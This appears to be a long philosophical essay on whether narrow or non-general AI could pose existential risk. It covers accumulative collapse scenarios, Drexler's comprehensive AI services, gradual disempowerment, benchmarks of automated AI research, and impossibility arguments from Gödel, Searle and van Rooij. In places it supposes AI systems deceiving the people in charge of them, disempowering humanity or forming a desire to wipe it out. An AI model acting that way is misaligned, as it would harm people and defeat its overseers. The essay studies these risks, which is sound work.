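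The strongest case is for calling this automation an existential risk factor. A nuclear war would leave humanity far less able to cope with a pandemic or any other threat, even if civilisation eventually recovered. A narrow AI warning system that made such a war more likely would therefore raise the chance of an existential catastrophe. A system would lower that chance if it reduced false alarms and left people as sceptical as Petrov was.

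## Many narrow systems together

People use thousands of AI systems at once, and some writers think that the combination matters more than any single system, such as a genome model or a warning system. They make two claims. One is that harms accumulate, so that many small disruptions weaken society until it collapses. The other is that narrow systems can combine their abilities, so that a collection of them could do what would otherwise take a general system.

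### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most scenarios for an AI catastrophe involve one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk. Her accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can alter the climate irreversibly.

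The reasoning comes from systems analysis, the study of how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to the others. When one power station fails, for example, the extra load can knock out its neighbours and then the whole grid. A decisive catastrophe has a single source whose effects quickly reach almost everything, while an accumulative one has many sources that each affect only some parts of society, and the damage grows because those parts depend on each other.

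Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for five kinds of harm that have been building up for years. She doesn't sort them by the kind of AI involved, but most seem to need only fairly narrow systems:

| Harm | The world in 2040 | AI it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | Image and text generators, recommender systems |
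| **I**nsecurity | Criminals turn household devices against power grids, and small laboratories engineer pathogens | Hacking tools, biological models |
| **S**urveillance and loss of **T**rust | Democracies watch their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves | Face recognition, spyware |
| **E**conomic destabilisation | Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and the top 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth | Systems that can replace people in many kinds of work |
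| **R**ights infringement | Routine profiling discriminates against some groups | Profiling software |

Against this background, the catastrophe unfolds in a few steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts stop essential services for billions of people.
3. Financial markets, which AI trading had already made unstable, collapse.
4. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to restore order.
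5. Errors in AI systems that hardly mattered in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
7. Recovery becomes extremely difficult, and the collapse may be irreversible.

This story is a weaker illustration than it could be. The hypothesis is that a modest shock can bring down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The economic strand also assumes very broad AI, which has taken over so much work that it even handles its own maintenance and creative development. (Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that her argument holds equally for narrower systems with extreme abilities.)

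The last step has hardly any evidence behind it, less than any other step. Wars and blackouts could kill an enormous number of people, but nothing in the scenario explains why the survivors couldn't rebuild over the next few centuries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which also divides some AI risks into decisive and accumulative, mentions an argument that an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link between a local failure and a permanent loss needs its own evidence.

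### From a news feed to a pandemic

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim. Their causal map links existing and near-term AI to known existential dangers through intermediate effects. AI affects power relations between states, between states and corporations, and between states and their citizens. It also affects what people know and believe, mainly through social media.

Some of the connections involve only a few steps. For example, AI surveillance gives a government more power over its citizens, which makes a permanently repressive regime more likely. Rivalry between states has the most connections. It can lead to an arms race in which developers neglect safety, or to a war between great powers, and it diverts money and attention from every other danger.

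One path through the information side of the map goes like this:

1. A social-media company lives on advertising, so it trains a recommender system to maximise the time people spend on its site.
2. Emotionally charged posts, often angry ones, hold people's attention, so the system shows more of them.
3. People mostly see posts that match their existing views, groups drift apart, and false claims spread. Others exploit this. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency gathered like-minded Facebook users into large groups and gradually primed them for disinformation.
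4. A pandemic begins. Quarantine, masks and vaccination all depend on public cooperation, but many people no longer trust the institutions that ask for it.
5. The disease spreads further and kills more people than it otherwise would have.

The AI on this path is very narrow, since it only ranks posts. COVID-19 provides some evidence for the fourth step, because misinformation about the disease and its vaccines spread widely on social media. The third step is less certain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say only that social media and its algorithms "arguably" drove the breakdown of shared understanding in the United States and elsewhere, and it is hard to separate the algorithms' effect from that of politicians, television and users.

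Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately left most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk off the map, so we can't use it to determine whether the net effect, Δ, is positive. The map doesn't show the sizes of the effects it does include, either. They tentatively rank rivalry between states as the most important and surveillance as less so, because rivalry has more connections, but they call such comparisons "speculative at best".

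### Risk factors, printing presses and repair

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that AI can be a risk factor, which is by definition different from a risk. In the example, the virus kills people and the news feed only makes it harder to stop. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis goes further, because the combined disruptions are themselves the catastrophe and no outside virus or asteroid is needed. A sceptic could object that a risk factor is not a risk, but that wouldn't answer her hypothesis.

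Another objection is that almost any technology would count as an existential risk factor. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the printing press helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. If a news feed counts, printing presumably does too.

The same is true of electricity, so the size of the effect is what matters. One reason to expect a larger effect from AI is that many institutions may come to rely on the same few models. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures could then become correlated. A fault in a widely used model could affect hospitals, banks and ministries on the same day, whereas a misprinted book misleads its readers. That is a reason to take AI more seriously than printing, but without a measurement of the effect, the objection keeps much of its force.

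The most serious objection is that societies repair damage. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose that AI does h units of new damage each year, and that society repairs a fraction ρ of the existing damage D:

D(next year) = (1 − ρ) · D(this year) + h

The damage doesn't grow forever. It levels off at h/ρ, the point where each year's repairs cancel out each year's new harm.

In an example with invented numbers, AI does 2 units of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage settles at 10. If society collapses at 50, a sudden shock of 15 raises the damage only to 25, and society recovers. If the repair rate falls to 5%, the damage climbs towards 40, and the same shock would eventually push it past 50, even though AI does no more harm each year than before.

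So a steady stream of small harms isn't enough to cause a collapse. The harms have to be very large compared with the repair rate, or AI has to damage society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh argues that this ability declines as the harms accumulate, but she doesn't show how fast.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and depict a society that slides towards disaster without any real opposition. In practice people resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so what goes wrong in one may not go wrong everywhere.

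This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Resistance also isn't always effective. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance can be dangerous too, since he expects that people who depend on AI could end up in open conflict with people who have lost out to it. His criticism makes a smooth slide into catastrophe less plausible, but serious danger remains.

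Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. But scientists produced vaccines within a year, and most of daily life eventually went back to normal. The pandemic is therefore evidence that shocks now spread quickly, not that the damage is permanent.

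### What would count against accumulation

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test. Ten years without a collapse would be only weak evidence against it, because the damage might still be building up. The same is true of recovery from a crisis, because the hypothesis allows for temporary recoveries. If the claim is only that a catastrophe *could* happen in this way, almost no observation would count against it. Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds and warning signs to future research, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

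A more specific, testable version of the claim is that as institutions rely more on AI, they take longer to recover from shocks of a similar size, and a failure in one sector spreads to more of the others. Researchers could test this by measuring how long it takes to restore electricity after a cyberattack, or how often a failure at a bank or a cloud provider disrupts hospitals, and comparing heavily automated sectors with less automated ones.

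If AI use rose steeply for a decade and recovery times in the most automated sectors stayed the same or fell, that would be good evidence against the hypothesis. Longer recoveries only in those sectors would support it. A defender might say that society could seem fine until it suddenly collapses. That is possible, but it gives up on predicting anything before the collapse, so other people have little reason to believe that one is coming.

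### Services that add up to a general system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He observes that companies mostly build AI to provide services, such as translation or image recognition. Each service does a bounded task and then stops. Drexler argues that a large enough range of these services, which he calls comprehensive AI services, could provide everything people might want from a superintelligence.

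A fixed collection of services wouldn't be general, however large it was, because someone would eventually need something that none of them did. Drexler's solution is to include services that develop new ones. When a client asks for something new, some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others propose a design, and others build it, test it and monitor how it performs. Drexler (2019) wrote in his conference slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

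Drexler's argument that such a collection is feasible has two premises. The first is that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, and the second is that AI research consists of human tasks. If both are true, AI will gradually automate AI research, including the development of new services. Drexler introduces the first premise as a hypothesis, and anyone who thinks strong AI is impossible will reject it. The argument therefore shows what form general capability could take without showing that it is achievable.

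He meant this to be partly reassuring. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still have no goal beyond translation. But he also warned that services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to bad actors, or feed addictions. He added that nobody fully understands when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

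Narrow systems can do tasks together that none of them could do alone. For example, a protein-design model and a program that writes letters can together design a new protein and order it from a laboratory. But errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes. Something also has to decide which system to use next.

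Today, a broad language model often coordinates the narrow systems. It can break a task into steps and pass some of them to specialised tools, so that the combination has the breadth of the model and the skill of the tools. The uneven abilities of current models are therefore less reassuring than they look, because a weakness matters much less if developers can cover it with an existing tool. For example, a model that plays chess poorly can use Stockfish, and one that understands proteins poorly can use AlphaFold.

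### A system that only does AI research

Perhaps the most important service would be AI research itself, since a system that was good at nothing else might still build a general one. Simple examples have existed for years. Drexler mentions programs that search for better neural network designs, although people had to define the set of designs to search.

The best recent evidence covers a larger part of the job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is part of what researchers call "taste". To separate this skill from programming, the study allowed the model under test only to describe experiments, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. The study used eight unpublished tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and gave each attempt up to 40 hours on one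 powerful graphics chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing time each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). It used less than half as much computing time as the best experts, and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

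Other results from the study are less dramatic. Models are reaching a given result much faster, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at judging whether an improvement was real or luck.

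None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. Either the tasks don't call for invention, or 40 hours of computing isn't enough for it.

The study doesn't test whether models can choose a worthwhile problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. So models appear to be better at working on a problem than at picking one, at least in that field.

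Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. This raised the estimated chance that improvements in research taste alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that a trend from small tasks with quick, clear feedback also holds for research at the largest companies.

All of these models are broad, so the results don't show that a system could be this good at AI research and bad at everything else. But they offer a small test of dividing up the work, as Drexler proposed. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned the experiments and a separate copy ran them, the multiplier was 0.84, compared with 0.80 when it did everything itself. That difference is well within the margin of error. Splitting the job between agents with restricted roles didn't make the research noticeably worse, though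 it cost nearly twice as much.

### When the whole is general and the parts are not

Drexler's services are a counterexample to the generality requirement if each one counts as a separate AI system, because together they could be as dangerous as a general system although none of them is general. But if the whole collection counts as one system, that system is general and meets the requirement, because it is competent at most tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

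It seems more sensible to treat the whole collection as one system when judging whether it is general. We say a person has general intelligence even though no single region of the brain has it. But the services have to work together without much help. If a person has to divide up an unfamiliar task and give each piece to the right service, much of the breadth comes from the person.

If a collection of narrow systems can count as general, the claim that only general AI could pose an existential risk is less useful to a sceptic. A sceptic who argues that nobody can build a general system would have to rule out collections as well as single machines, and showing that each available AI system does only one thing would no longer be enough.

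The research system differs because it builds the system that does the harm rather than being part of it. The requirement is satisfied here, since the danger comes from the general system that it builds. People can ignore this route if they are certain that neither humans nor AI could build a general system, but not if they only think the problem is too hard for human researchers.

Accumulating harms are a bigger problem for the two-step reasoning. Trading algorithms, spyware and news feeds don't work together on anything, so neither the parts nor the whole would be general. The requirement could still be literally true, since no single system would pose an existential risk, but the conclusion that AI poses no such risk would be false.

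### Does gradual disempowerment need general AI?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines the two claims, arguing that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. People influence these institutions through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the institutions need them. A government would have less reason to listen to its people if its revenue and security came from machines instead of taxpayers and soldiers.

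The full version of the argument depends on AI that can replace people across most work. Kulveit and colleagues expect machine alternatives to people in "almost all societal functions", and contrast this with earlier automation, which took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others. A separate system for each function would be enough, but together the systems would have to cover nearly everything, so this is another case where the combination would be close to general even if no single system was.

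A more limited version might require AI to do much less. A government could depend far less on the public if AI replaced its soldiers, police and tax inspectors, even if AI could not replace teachers or nurses. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. Much of that security work, such as recognising faces and tracking phones, is quite narrow.

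However, the teachers, the nurses and the engineers who keep the electricity on could still strike. The Hollywood writers had some leverage because the studios couldn't do without them. A loss of power is existential only if it is permanent, and people have a better chance of reversing it when more work still depends on them. Breadth may therefore matter more for whether people can regain control than for whether they lose it.

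Being needed doesn't guarantee power, though. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still kept control for generations. With narrow AI, a regime might surveil people well enough to prevent the kinds of escapes and revolts that helped end slavery, even if people still did most of the work. To be an existential catastrophe, such a regime would also have to cover the world, or at least outlast every country it didn't control.

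## What a proof that strong AI is impossible would have to show

The sceptic's second premise is that nobody can build an AI system with general capability. A proof of this would be good news even for people who reject the first premise, because it would rule out superintelligence and leave fewer dangers. But "impossible" can mean several things, some much more reassuring than others.

### Three strengths of impossibility

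A perpetual motion machine is impossible in the strongest sense because it would break the laws of physics, whatever its materials or budget.

Other things are possible in principle but take more resources than anyone could get. Chess has very roughly 10^44 legal positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to finish, so nobody will ever find perfect play that way.

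Still other things are impossible only by a particular method. No propeller aircraft can fly to the Moon, because propellers need air. That is about as certain as anything in engineering, but people went to the Moon by rocket.

Claims about strong AI can have any of these strengths:

| Claim | What could support it | Does it establish the second premise? |
|---|---|---|
| No machine could have general capability | A theorem or a law of physics | Yes |
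| No machine could have it with resources that people can obtain | A minimum for the computing power, energy or data that any method would need | Yes, for as long as the resources stay out of reach |
| No machine built by present methods could have it | A theorem about those methods, or experiments with them | No |

A sceptic could point to a resource limit instead of proving that strong AI is impossible in principle, but the limit would have to apply to every method. The chess calculation covers only one method, checking every position, and doesn't rule out a more efficient way to play perfectly.

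An argument about present methods can't rule out the risk, because researchers can change their methods. It might still show that people have more time to prepare. How much more depends on how wide a range of methods the argument rules out. If no digital computer could be generally capable, nearly all of today's AI research would fail to produce strong AI. If the problem were only with training on text, researchers might only need to add something to their current methods. Experiments are good evidence for such claims, although past failures are evidence only about the methods people have tried.

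Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many limits on AI, but they have not proved that strong AI is impossible. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results, some without a rigorous proof. None states that general capability is impossible, and the survey assumes from the start that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. Several concern people's ability to predict, verify or control AI systems, and these give little reason to worry less about strong AI. Sceptics therefore rely on other arguments. For instance, van Rooij and co-authors argue that learning human-like intelligence from data would take impossible resources, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model the human mind mathematically.

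### The brain as an existence proof

There is a short argument that general capability is possible in principle:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. People have general capability because of their brains.

Therefore a physical system can have general capability.

The brain is an "existence proof", an example that shows something is possible even if nobody knows how to make another. Anyone who claims that no physical system could be generally capable would most likely have to argue that the mind isn't entirely physical. Some philosophers believe this, but the view is contested, and relying on it to dismiss the risk would be a large gamble.

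Searle, one of the best-known critics of AI, accepted the existence proof. He answered the question of whether a machine could think by saying, "We are precisely such machines." He thought an artificial machine could think too if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes thought. He considered it an empirical question whether this requires the same materials as the brain, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.

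Human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, but they don't prove that people are clever enough to build a generally capable machine, that they could build it from silicon, or that a digital computer would be enough. Similarly, the Sun proves that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and still haven't built a commercial power station. Brains also don't prove that superintelligence is possible, since no human brain is superintelligent.

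A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so a generally capable system doesn't have to use much energy. Finding the design could take far more resources than running it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, and it tested its designs on an enormous number of animals. A sceptic can therefore accept the brain as an existence proof and still argue that people could never have enough resources for the search.

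### Gödel's theorem and the minds of mathematicians

The most famous attempt to prove that no machine can match the mind starts from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a machine to check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system can do a certain amount of arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

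Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any given system. This "Gödel sentence" is about numbers, but it amounts to "This sentence is not provable in this system." If the system proved the sentence, it would have proved something false and contradicted itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

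The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that when one formal system cannot prove a sentence, another always can, if only by adopting it as an axiom. The first theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, though people often take it to mean that.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the theorem that minds are not machines:

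1. A machine has a limited number of parts and kinds of operation, so it corresponds to a formal system. The statements it can produce as true are the ones that the system can prove.
2. A machine that fully modelled the mind would have to be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine could not produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person can see that the sentence is true.

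Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Lucas argues that adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't answer him, because the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences automatically would have another that it never adds. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he looks for something it can't do. Lucas says the opponent loses every time, however many machines are proposed.

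The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a new version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the steps, which run roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
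3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But she reached it using only her own reasoning and the assumption that she is F, which is everything F′ contains. So F′ can prove it after all.

This is a contradiction, so Penrose rejects the assumption that F captures her reasoning. He concludes that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can reproduce, probably quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells.

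The main reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel proved only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A suitable machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and Lucas's argument works only if people can know this about any system proposed as a model of the mind.

People aren't that good at spotting inconsistency. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system of Church's own, and two other logicians later proved that this system was inconsistent. Mathematicians also took 11 years to find the mistake in an 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map.

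Penrose's argument has the same weakness in its second step, where the mathematician knows her reasoning is sound. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and only statements they consider "unassailably" true should count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this answer too vague to help.

Lucas anticipated this objection. He argued that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people give up when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. He also thought that people have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all. Even if they do, the assumption could be false, because a contradiction could lie somewhere nobody has looked. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised another possibility, that a person might be a machine so complicated that nobody could work out its program, let alone write down its Gödel sentence.

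Gödel himself argued more cautiously that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but recognised that his theorems didn't prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail. The philosopher Raatikainen agrees, and counts both Gödel and the computing pioneer Alan Turing among those who rejected drawing such direct conclusions about the mind from the theorems. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* goes further and derives an inconsistency from the arithmetic that Lucas attributes to the mind.

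Even if Lucas was right, his conclusion wouldn't establish the sceptic's second premise. He accepted that a machine might outdo the human mind "in nearly all respects", and that people could build one to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, though never all of it. He admitted that the question the machine can't answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". A machine could be generally capable without recognising its own Gödel sentence. The philosopher Koellner treats the dispute as one about the mathematical output of idealised minds and idealised machines, which is very different from what a real machine could do to people.

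Lucas allowed that a very complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, though he would then have stopped calling it a machine. His conclusion about machines would survive, but the system could still threaten people. Penrose leaves a similar possibility open, because if brains use unusual physics, engineers might learn to build machines that use it too.

### Searle's Chinese Room

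Searle argues against strong AI in his own sense of the term, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people hand in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are giving him stories and questions about them, or that he is giving them answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

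The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses this to two premises:

1. If Searle's strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.

Therefore Searle's strong AI is false.

Many critics reply that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

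Other critics suggest that running the program creates a second mind, separate from Searle's. For example, if someone asks in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast. Still others agree that the room understands nothing but think that a robot could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one.

Philosophers have argued for more than 45 years about whether strong AI is possible, but we can judge whether AI is dangerous without settling that question. If Searle is right, a machine can do a job well without understanding it, so a machine that understands nothing could still do harm, for example by breaking into a power station.

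Searle compares a computer simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. This may be right about understanding, but it doesn't apply to performance. A simulated chess player produces real chess moves, and a program that simulates a con artist's emails can defraud real people.

Searle nevertheless later used his argument against fears of an AI takeover. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* quotes his view that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He granted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he thought that the fear of a malicious superintelligence depends on its malice being real, and that real malice would require consciousness.

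In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström points out that Searle admitted that a computer might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a computer would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, whether or not it was conscious. Häggström calls these structures "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", where the z stands for "zombie".

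Häggström gives the example of a chess program that improves by playing against itself. It may develop a habit of putting both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. It has then formed a new z-desire, which isn't a real desire, but that doesn't help its opponent. Häggström asks why a superintelligence couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in much the same way.

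His example shows that a lack of consciousness wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from forming such a z-desire, though it doesn't show that one *would* form it. Anyone who expects machines to stay harmless therefore needs an argument about their behaviour. Searle himself found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they saw. In its catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "AI Can't be Conscious" and "Superintelligence is Impossible" as separate objections, and it is best to treat them that way.

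### Three tests for an impossibility argument

An argument that strong AI is impossible must not also rule out human intelligence. One way to check is to replace the machine with a person and see whether the argument still works. Whiteley did this to Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. People seem to have blind spots that resemble Gödel sentences but are still generally capable.

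It is a similar mistake to conclude from the "no free lunch" theorems that no machine can be good at learning in general. According to these theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem is equally likely. The same reasoning would rule out people, since a brain also has to learn from limited experience. People manage because the real world is much more regular than a random choice from all possible worlds, and a machine can use the same regularities. To rule out machines without also ruling out people, an argument has to identify something that brains have and machines can't have. Penrose tried to do this with microtubules, which are structures inside brain cells.

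A proof would also have to rule out good-enough performance, whereas many theorems rule out only perfection. Rice's theorem, for example, implies that no program can determine for every possible program whether it would ever delete a particular file, but security software still catches many malicious programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe limits of this kind as limits on perfect certainty.

They make a similar point about the "good regulator" theorem, which is roughly that the simplest ideal controller has to mirror the system it controls. The theorem applies to optimal control, but a controller can be good enough without being optimal. A machine would only have to be better than people to outwit them. Stockfish, for example, beats every human at chess, although nobody has worked out perfect play.

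Finally, the proof would have to cover the capabilities that could let a machine cause a catastrophe. A proof that no machine could fall in love or write a great novel would leave open whether one could break into computers, design a pathogen or deceive the people in charge of it.

It is hard for an argument to pass all three tests at once. Some people are very good at hacking, planning and deception, though none of them is perfect. The argument would have to rest on an obstacle that prevents every machine people could afford to build from matching these people, but that didn't prevent evolution from producing them.

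## Intractable learning and unmodelled minds

Two recent impossibility arguments treat the brain as an ordinary physical system. The first is that training a machine to behave like a person would take an impossible amount of time. The second is that nobody can find the mathematics such a machine would need.

The argument about time comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could think like a person in principle, but they offer a formal proof that nobody can build such a machine in practice. The Dutch trade publication Computable quoted van Rooij calling human-level AI "impossible" and reported that there would never be enough computing power to create it through machine learning.

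### How computer scientists measure difficulty

A problem's difficulty depends on how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, a computer that does a billion steps a second needs a thousandth of a second for size 100. If the problem takes 2ⁿ steps, the same computer needs 13 days for size 50 and about 40 trillion years for size 100.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and intractable otherwise.

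Many problems, such as large sudokus, have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked solutions NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations, such as what somebody says when a friend cancels dinner. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of zeros and ones, with s at most n digits long. The distribution D describes how likely each pair is.

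Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed size, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score that A would get by picking behaviours at random. The margin above chance, ε(n), can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The probability with which Ingenia must succeed can be equally small.

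The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors or bias, Ingenia can use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if Ingenia can't succeed under these conditions, real engineers can't succeed at their harder task either.

### From a coin-flip puzzle to human behaviour

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a stream of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict the label every time or no short program can do noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to find out which is true.

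That sounds easy, because the two cases are so different. But in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that the puzzle is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
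4. If that program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara showed to be impossible.

Therefore no fast learning method solves Ingenia's problem.

Computer scientists call such an argument a reduction, because it turns one problem into another. Van Rooij and colleagues named the result the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. On their view, current systems are "decoys" that look human in casual tests but fail in rigorous ones. They also reject the idea of building the mind piece by piece, because if engineers could make and assemble the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

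Their more modest conclusion is that nobody can call human-level AI *inevitable* without a tractable procedure that is bound to find it. That is reasonable, but a search without that guarantee might still succeed. A sceptic who wants to dismiss the risk needs the much stronger claim that the search will fail.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples.

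The reduction needs the second meaning, because Step 2 works only if the method can learn from every distribution. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The paper's appendix requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

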